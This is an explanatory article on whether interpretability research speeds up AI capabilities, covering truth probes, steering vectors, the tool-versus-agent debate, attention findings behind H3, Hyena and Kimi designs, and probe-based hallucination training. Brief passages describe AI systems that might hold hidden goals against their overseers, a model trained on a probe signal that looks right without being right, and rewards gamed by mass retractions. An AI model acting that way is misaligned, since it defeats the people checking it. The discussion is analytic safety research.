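# Does interpretability research speed up AI capabilities? How the cost looks if AI is a tool or an agent

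## Interpretability, capabilities spillover and two views of AI

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. It is needed because of how developers build modern AI. They train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on enormous amounts of text, and the model acquires its own strategies for answering questions instead of following steps that a person wrote out. Those strategies are encoded in the billions of calculations the model performs for each word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes them as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

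Much interpretability research aims to make AI safer or more dependable. But engineers who understand why a model works are also better placed to build a stronger one, so the research may speed up AI progress as a side effect. How much that matters depends partly on the size of the effect and partly on whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent with aims of its own, which is an older disagreement.

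### Looking inside a language model

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave four fairly small language models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which processes text in 32 successive layers. After each layer, the model has a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or punctuation mark (roughly, since it splits some words into pieces). These numbers are its activations, the values a model computes internally while it processes an input.

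A number in the list seldom means much alone. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early researchers studied neurons one by one and found that many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that the activations encode, often as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers. Anthropic, for example, found features that become active when a question concerns something familiar to the model. These features switch off a default refusal, so the model answers. VentureBeat described how this mechanism misfires when the model recognizes a name but lacks the specific facts, so that the refusal stays off and the model makes something up.

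Poulis and colleagues tested whether truth is a feature of this kind. They took 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and recorded the model's activations at the closing full stop, where they can reflect the whole sentence. They then trained a probe on 1,116 of the statements. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's activations. Theirs multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. It classified the held-out statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards.

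Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested an even simpler method on an earlier set of the same city sentences. It subtracts the average activations over the false statements from the average over the true ones, and uses the difference as a direction. Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands. If true statements average (2, 5) and false ones (−1, 5), the direction is (3, 0), so only the first activation helps tell them apart. For a new statement with activations (1.8, 5.2), subtracting the midpoint of the two averages, (0.5, 5), leaves (1.3, 0.2). Multiplying this by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 3.9. The logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns that into a probability of 0.98 that the statement is true.

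Probes quickly run into limits. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe of Poulis and colleagues sorted negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, which suggests that it had learned something about wording rather than truth. The problem went away in the middle layers. Counting was harder, and a probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

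Even a good score may reflect only what can be predicted from the words of the sentence. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes placing every score between a floor, the score that some simple part of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, the highest score that the full input could achieve. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 covers only a quarter of the available range. Garg applied a floor computed from the text alone to four influential claims about what language models represent, including one about truth. Some of the claims held up, but for others the text explained most of the result.

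The direction that a probe finds can also serve to change what the model does. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait or behaviour. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which h stands for the activations at some layer, v for the vector and α for the strength of the intervention:

new h = h + αv

In the two-number model, adding (3, 0) to the average false statement (−1, 5) gives the average true one, (2, 5). Marks and Tegmark did the equivalent in two Llama-2 models, applying a direction computed from sentences about cities to statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels true ones. With a difference-of-averages direction from plain and negated city sentences, the 13-billion-parameter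 model scored 0.85 for the change from false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, the more common way to train a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So a direction that detects a property accurately may still work poorly for changing it.

Steering can also target properties other than truth. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and uses the result to shift a text's sentiment. Other researchers have steered honesty, harmlessness and refusal, all without retraining the model. But the results vary a good deal. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that early optimism has faded, and that success often depends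 more on the examples used to build a vector than on the model.

### Capabilities spillover and its two routes

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do and how efficiently its developers can get it to do those things. Capabilities spillover is any gain in capabilities from research whose stated aim was understanding or safety.

The word "spillover" is a little misleading because it suggests an accident. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, including more precise control and improved network design. They also list better training and better inference (running a finished model) among the field's aims. By that standard, successful interpretability research will produce some capability gains on purpose. The same change can improve both safety and capability, since a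 chatbot that makes fewer false statements is both safer and a better product.

Interpretability research can spill over into capabilities through its findings or through its tools. A finding can give someone an idea for a better model. In a hypothetical case, an engineer reads that truth probes fail once a model has to keep a count. The engineer suspects that the model has no good place to store intermediate results, and tries an architecture (the layout of a model's layers and connections) that provides one. This kind of spillover requires little beyond the published finding, and the improved model need not contain the probe or any other interpretability tool.

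On the instrument route, developers use the interpretability method itself to train or steer a model. A company might add a truth vector to its chatbot's activations whenever the chatbot answers a question, or reward the model during training each time a probe classifies its statement as true. The company needs a method that works and access to the model's activations, but little or no general understanding of language models.

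Both routes appear in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led interpretability work at OpenAI. Hubinger stressed that the post was his interpretation and might not match Olah's actual beliefs. The idea route appears as "deliberate design", Olah's hope that researchers would improve models by understanding why they work, instead of trying techniques on benchmarks to see which ones help. Olah also hoped that people could use the instrument route to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself.

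According to Hubinger's post, interpretability research probably does speed up capabilities, but Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm. The argument depends on whether designing architectures from understanding can beat automated search. If it can, AI progress speeds up, but the whole field also moves towards systems that people understand, which should help a great deal with safety. If it cannot, neither the acceleration nor that safety benefit happens.

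Acceleration and a new culture of understanding look less closely linked than this argument requires. A single useful hint can make models better without changing how the rest of the field works. The argument also barely applies to the instrument route, because a steering vector can improve a product whether or not anyone designs an architecture from first principles. And a model trained on an interpretability signal may end up looking right in the researchers' interface without being right, a danger Olah and coauthors themselves had pointed out.

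### The tool view and the agent view

How much harm a given amount of spillover does depends on what it speeds up. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

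Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best. The user then takes that route or asks for another. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent executes the action. The post *Tools versus agents* illustrates this with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. On Karnofsky's definitions, a tool would display both plans, and its user would presumably reject the first, while an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher.

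Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all ordinary software, so Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and that tools would be much safer than agents. One reply was that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that this called for security measures against reckless programmers rather than a theory of friendly agents. Gwern's essay argues for agents on competitive grounds, and according to Hubinger, Olah mostly agreed with it.

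In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, moved the argument from the single program to the whole industry. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, that would come to include the service of developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others, and progress would not depend on them. In his proposal, AI research automates itself at an accelerating rate. A chapter of the report covers the risks, including that AI services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

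The word "agent" is now ambiguous because Karnofsky's definition combined two properties that have since turned out to be separable. In one sense, an agent is a product that acts through software by opening files, running programs and sending messages on a user's behalf. Today's leading AI products are plainly agents in this sense, and anyone who expected AI only to display suggestions was wrong about that. In a stronger sense, an agent has goals of its own, which persist from one task to the next and which it would protect against the people in charge of it. A program can book flights without asking for approval at each step and still have no such goals. The current dispute is about whether more capable systems will develop them.

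On the tool view, AI systems are products whose main risks are failure and misuse by people. Interpretability is then a kind of reliability engineering, like working out why a bridge cracks. "AI as Normal Technology" takes a position close to this. On the agent view, AI systems may come to pursue goals against human interests, and interpretability is a way to detect a hidden goal before the system acts on it. People who hold this view have more reason to fear anything that brings powerful systems closer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned that interpretability research could become dangerous for that reason if it goes well.

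Looking at a product from outside will not settle which view is right. Karnofsky's tool was safe partly because its programmers had written the "calculate" and "display" steps themselves and could see that it did nothing else. Nobody writes such steps into a language model, so if training had given the model some further aim, reading the model's code would not reveal that aim. This is a large part of why people with either view want better ways to look inside.

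Few researchers hold either view in pure form. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The clusters are correlations, so a person can hold beliefs from both. Some 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 114%, so at least about 14% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Even the AI safety researchers averaged 2.57 on the five-point scale for the statement about tools, not far from neutral. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and AI products have changed a good deal since, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

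The disagreement also seems to be mostly about what will happen, and much less about what people value. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Among these guests, who aren't a representative sample, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For instance, the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would both regard human extinction as intolerable, and they see today's AI systems in much the same way. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A dispute about forecasts allows for degrees of belief, so a researcher can take the tool view of today's systems and still give the agent view a fair chance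 of being right about their successors.

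## How findings about attention led to new model designs

The best-documented examples of the idea route, in which a published finding helps someone design a better model, concern attention. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another, and it is one of the most expensive parts to run on long texts. Engineers therefore had a commercial reason to study any finding that explained what attention was doing, regardless of who found it or why.

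### What attention does and what it costs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. In the usual notation:

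output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for the whole text, d is the number of entries in a key, and the softmax function turns scores into weights.

Attention compares each query with every earlier key, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and doubling the length quadruples it. While the model writes an answer, it must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. More efficient substitutes for attention existed by 2022, but they produced noticeably worse language models, and it was unclear why.

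### Induction heads

Part of the answer came from Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that the company's researchers had earlier found in very small transformers. It continues patterns of the form [A][B]...[A] by predicting [B]. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and, some paragraphs later, gets to "Ms" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

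1. In an early layer, one head copies information from each token to the token after it. The activations at "Okafor" now encode the name and also the fact that "Ms" came just before.
2. At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Ms". "Okafor" gets a high score.
3. The later head copies "Okafor" forward and so raises its probability as the next token.

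The later head is the induction head. It depends on the earlier one, which is why the team found induction heads in two-layer models but not one-layer models. The procedure works for any A and B, even in a string of random tokens, so the model can't be relying on memorized phrases.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, in a looser form that also matches similar tokens, account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short early phase of training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same phase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the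 heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models they had only correlational evidence, and they present the general claim as a hypothesis.

The team said its motive was safety, and hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers deal with current safety problems more systematically and anticipate later ones.

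### H3 and Hyena

One of the cheaper substitutes for attention was the state space model, which carries a state of fixed size from token to token instead of comparing every pair of tokens:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

In these equations u is the input, x the state, y the output, and the capital letters are matrices. A program can also compute all the outputs together with a fast Fourier transform, in time proportional to n log n. For 1,024 tokens, n² is about a million and n log₂ n about ten thousand. For 65,536 tokens, the figures are 4.3 billion and one million. (Constant factors, which this leaves out, matter a good deal in practice.)

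In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models were worse at language than transformers. They trained two-layer models on two toy tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model gets pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". Guessing would score 5% on the first task and 25% on the second. The team also trained 12-layer models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

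| Layer type | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | (all layers use attention) |

From the failures of the two older designs, Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked a way to store the token that follows a particular event and a way to compare tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to supply both:

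output = Q ⊙ Diag(Shift(K) ⊙ V)

Shift and Diag are two small state space models, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Shift delays each key by one position, so in the pair "a 3", the key for "a" lines up with the value for "3". Multiplying the two passes the 3 to Diag only because "a" came just before it. Diag stores the 3 for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when "a" appears again. The delay does much the same job as the early head in Anthropic's two-head mechanism.

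H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0. The team then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard collection of texts, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second, against 520 for a comparable transformer.

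The results in the table suggest that the toy tasks mattered less than the paper claims. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but had better perplexity. With two attention layers added, its perplexity reached 19.8, almost level with the H3 hybrid, although without them it had failed the induction task almost completely. So a couple of ordinary attention layers can provide most of the benefit of the recall-inspired design. The toy tasks also played no part in making the models fast on real chips, which the team did by writing FlashConv, a new algorithm suited to the hardware.

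The interpretability finding helped H3 but probably wasn't necessary. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, written years before anyone had described an induction head. They took the multiplications from earlier work on more efficient attention. Anthropic's paper gave them a reason to think that these toy tasks, out of the many they could have picked, were relevant to real language. That was useful because each full training run is expensive.

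*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) relied on such tests more heavily. The team, which included several people who had worked on H3, described its tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and added harder versions, with longer sequences and more possible tokens. Researchers can use a vocabulary of ten tokens to check whether a design can do recall at all, then enlarge the vocabulary to see how quickly it breaks down. The team used the results to choose between ways of building a layer that alternates long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens) with entry-by-entry multiplication. H3 is the special case in which the layer goes through these two steps twice.

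On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. At about 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile. The paper reports that it did so with 20% less training compute, though the operation counts it lists (3.93 × 10¹⁹ against 4.77 × 10¹⁹) give about 18%. The smaller pair of models used practically the same amount of compute as each other. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as an optimized version of attention on 64,000 tokens and twice as fast on 8,000, but it had no speed advantage below roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

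The ranking of designs on the toy tasks agreed with their ranking on the Pile, which makes this the clearest case of an interpretability finding saving engineers some work. But the tests measure behaviour, so anyone can run them without looking inside a model. The interpretability work contributed the argument for using them.

### Recall tests in later hybrid models

Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard part of large models, but engineers kept testing recall. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with 48 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, which replaces three of every four attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a layer that needs less computation.

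The cheap layer belongs to a family called linear attention. It stores keys and values in a matrix S whose size never changes, and it updates the matrix at each token. In Gated DeltaNet, the immediate predecessor of Moonshot's layer, the update is:

new S = (I − βkkᵀ) αS + βkvᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. The rest of the formula corrects whatever S already holds for the key k. If S holds a 3 under some key and the text now pairs that key with a 5, the simplest kind of linear attention adds the two to get 8. With no fading and β set to 1, Gated DeltaNet replaces the 3 with 5. With β at 0.5, it moves halfway, to 4. Moonshot modified Gated DeltaNet by giving each row of S its own α, so the layer can drop some information quickly and keep the rest.

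Moonshot tested this on tasks based on those in the H3 paper. In the multi-query form of associative recall, the model gets pairs such as "A 1 C 3 B 0 M 8 G 5 E 4" followed by "B G", and should answer "0 5". *Kimi Linear* reports that the new layer was the most accurate of the linear designs on this and two other synthetic tasks, at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and that it learned recall much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2, a well-known alternative without the correcting step, failed all three tasks.

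After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the full-size hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an otherwise matching model with full attention in every layer scored 47.2. The hybrid averaged 54.5 on several long-text tests, compared with 52.2 for the other model. Zhang and colleagues also report that the hybrid uses up to 75% less KV cache, as expected if only a quarter of its layers keep one, and generates up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens.

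Zhang and colleagues say they used the recall task because performance on it correlates closely with language modelling, and they credit *Zoology*, a 2023 paper on recall by Simran Arora and colleagues. They present the layer itself as a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, and their argument does not rely on induction heads. The 2022 finding had led indirectly to one of the tests, but Moonshot did not need it to design the layer.

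Recall matters more for the decision to keep some full attention. Zhang and colleagues give poor long-context retrieval as the main weakness of purely linear models and the reason for the hybrid. They tested several mixtures in smaller models. Perplexity on held-back text was 5.65 with three linear layers to each full-attention layer, 5.82 with fifteen to one, and 5.77 with full attention everywhere. They compared the ratios by trial and error, and an engineer could have arrived at the same mixture that way alone. But the engineers knew what to compensate for because they knew that a fixed-size memory loses details.

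Other developers have adopted the same family of layers. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses Gated DeltaNet. So does the later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which *DeltaLog* (2026), a study of how to run such layers faster, used as its Gated DeltaNet test model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Moonshot's layer, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, added about 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 to 6 in mathematics. The model's developers chose Moonshot's layer because of those results.

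### Attention sinks and streaming

The other finding began with an odd pattern in which many attention heads learn to put nearly all their weight on the first token. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. If four tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 25%, and the head mixes in a quarter of each token's value whether or not that helps. If the first token's score is 4 and the other three are 0, the first gets about 95% of the weight and the others get under 2% each. When the first token's value carries little information, this effectively switches the head off. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

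In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) came across attention sinks while working on chatbots that run for a very long time. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the size of the KV cache, but a model's predictions deteriorate badly once the first tokens drop out. This happens because the heads had been putting their unneeded weight on the first token, and when it is removed, that weight lands on tokens that do carry information. The remedy is to keep a few of the earliest tokens permanently, along with the recent ones.

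Ordinary models needed several of these early tokens to run stably. Xiao and colleagues tested whether one would be enough by training two models of 160 million parameters under identical conditions, except that one had a special sink token at the start of every training text. Both learned about equally well, and the model trained with the sink token needed only that token to run stably.

The finding was close to necessary for this method. Someone might have thought of keeping the first few tokens by luck, but there was no particular reason to try it before the attention maps showed where the weight was going. The gain is narrow, though. The method lets an existing model keep running in a fixed amount of memory, but the model loses access to whatever has left the window of recent tokens.

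### Gated attention

In 2025 the Qwen team found a way to make the sinks largely disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate:

gated output = output ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the layer's input at the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the logistic function, so every gate lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 shuts the head off, so the head no longer needs a sink to do that.

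The team compared more than 30 variants, mostly in a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active at a time, trained on 400 billion tokens. The best variant lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. It also raised scores from 58.8 to 60.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9 to 55.3 on school mathematics problems. Using twice as many extra parameters to enlarge another part of the model lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The gates added less than 2% to running time.

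The gates also made training more stable. At a higher learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without gates failed to train in a trillion-token run. The version with gates finished and did slightly better than it had at the lower rate. The gains were largest when the team extended models to texts longer than those they had trained on. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the model with gates scored 66.6 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 37.5 for the model without them, and 58.8 compared with 31.7 at 128,000 tokens.

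It would be easy to tell this as a story in which researchers found attention sinks, removed them and got a better model. The paper describes a different order of events. The team began with gates, which are an old device in neural networks, tried them in many positions and then investigated why the best one worked. Their main explanations are that the gate adds a non-linear step between two multiplications that would otherwise collapse into one, and that it filters out material irrelevant to the current token. The disappearance of the sinks follows from the filtering. Their own measurements allow a rough check on how much it matters:

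| Gate on the attention output | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| Separate gate for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Separate gate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8 |

A gate that can't close barely changes the sink but still gives nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Sharing one gate among the heads gives about 85% of the improvement, with 30% of attention still on the first token. Sinks therefore explain little of the improvement in perplexity. They may explain more of the gain on long texts, since a model that depends on a sink could have trouble when engineers change how it encodes positions. Qiu and colleagues suggest this explanation but acknowledge that they have no rigorous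 one. Within the original training length, the models with and without gates scored almost the same on RULER.

So the sink finding helped the Qwen team understand their result and may have drawn them to long texts, but they did not need it to find the gate. An earlier paper is a clearer example of a finding about attention leading to a new design. Qiu and colleagues name a 2023 study by Yelysei Bondarenko, Markus Nagel and Tijmen Blankevoort as their closest predecessor. Bondarenko's team wanted to make models easier to compress, which extreme activations make hard, so they gave attention heads a gate that let them "do nothing" without producing such activations.

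### Whether any of this reached leading models

H3 alarmed some AI safety researchers. The danger that interpretability would speed up capabilities had been mostly theoretical, and H3 looked like a real example. It fed a debate in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan thought H3 should change few minds. Other researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working as models grew. Chan attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat structure that people build in by hand. Chan also noted that because so few advances last, one case is weak evidence either way, and that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

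Chan has been right so far about H3 and Hyena themselves, but the broader claim looks weaker now. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and counts it as a frontier-level model. Of the 93 layers in its main stack, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention with gates. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, Moonshot kept all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaced the full attention in the other 24 with a gated form that selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token. Raschka also lists Kimi Delta Attention in another developer's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether those contain anything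 similar.

The gate has the more direct connection to K3. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's engineers credit the Qwen team's work for their output gate and mention that the gate relieves attention sinks. In their small-scale comparison, removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67. The connection from induction heads is weaker and less direct. It runs through a toy task that others had invented earlier, which Moonshot used to check a layer it had derived another way.

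There is also no good way to quantify either contribution. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot reports that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, but it attributes this to Kimi Delta Attention together with a change in how layers connect, a sparser design, and better data and training methods. It is no longer true that nothing derived even partly from interpretability research has reached a leading model or survived scaling. But these cases still seem to support a weaker version of Chan's claim, that no leading model gets a large and identifiable part of its ability from an interpretability finding.

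Most of the people involved were not doing safety research. Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for studying attention heads. Fu, Poli, Xiao, Qiu, Zhang and their colleagues wanted models that were faster, cheaper or better with long texts, and several of them studied the inner workings of models because it helped with that. If Anthropic had kept its paper on induction heads private, the Stanford engineers would have lost a good argument for their choice of tests, but they would still have had the 2016 recall task and a set of state space models that failed it. Engineers discovered attention sinks because their chatbots kept breaking, so secrecy among safety researchers would not have affected that discovery.

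## How interpretability is used to steer and train models

The effect of using interpretability tools in training is easier to measure than the influence of the attention findings. Developers build a probe or a steering vector into the training process, so researchers can train one model with it and another without it, then compare them.

Most of this work concerns post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewards are easy to compute for mathematics and code because a program can check the result. Checking a biography takes far more work because a person, or a strong model with web search, has to look up every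 claim.

### Features as Rewards

Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, tried to avoid that expense by reading the reward from a model's own activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

The method relies on signs in a model's activations that a claim is doubtful, even when the model states it confidently. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, suggests why a model might not use these signs. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, for example, or the part of the model that checks a fact may have little connection to the part that writes the sentence.

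To get labelled examples, the team first had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out nearly five million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It judged 23% of them unsupported, or about 15 per answer. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew it.

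From these labels the team trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localization probe marks where each claim starts and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

These probes are more complex than a single direction. The localization probe is a small transformer with four layers, and the others use attention to combine activations from many tokens.

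Each step of the reinforcement learning then works like this:

1. The model in training answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. The localization and classification probes run on the frozen copy's activations and flag claims that have at least a 70% estimated chance of being false.
3. The system collects 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim.
4. The frozen copy, prompted to act as a judge, checks whether each attempt is readable and specific. Unreadable attempts get −0.2. Vague ones get 0, and so do attempts that defend the claim.
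5. The correction or retraction probe scores the remaining attempts.
6. Training makes the attempts that beat their group's average more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model could collect rewards by retracting everything. The team therefore reduced the reward for retractions. Apart from upper and lower limits, it is:

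retraction reward = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the probe's score, and λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. When p is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the reward is 0.455 for a retraction and 0.8 for a sufficiently specific correction. If the group's average reward is 0.3, training pushes the model towards both, but more strongly towards the correction.

### What the training achieved

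After 360 steps, Prasad and colleagues measured a 58% fall in hallucinations. That figure describes the trained model together with the probes, which keep running while it answers. When they flag a claim, the system inserts a correction or retraction into the text and the model continues from there. These are the averages over three runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

| Set-up | Hallucinations left per answer | Fall |
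|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Original Gemma with probes running | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma with probes running, best of 32 attempts | 7.4 | 58% |

The change to the model itself is modest, and more than half of the 58% does not require reinforcement learning. The largest part of the effect comes from the model making fewer false claims after it sees corrections in its own text. Choosing the best of 32 attempts adds only about one percentage point over a single attempt.

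The probes do seem to have helped in ways that simpler methods could not. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by 39% with the probes running, but had essentially no effect in the model alone. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts for each flagged claim dealt with 34% of the real hallucinations, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own attempts in words. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its stated grades made it hallucinate more.

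Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to supply the rewards for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, about 90 times the $3,818 they spent on computing rewards with probes. Goodfire instead gives roughly $2,500 for training over all 360 steps. Neither the $3,818 nor the $2,500 appears to include the Gemini labels that the team needed to build the probes, and a developer would have to buy new labels for each new behaviour.

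The checks for side effects were mostly reassuring. The score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time. The probes also still worked on the trained model's activations, but that does not settle whether such training spoils interpretability as an independent test.

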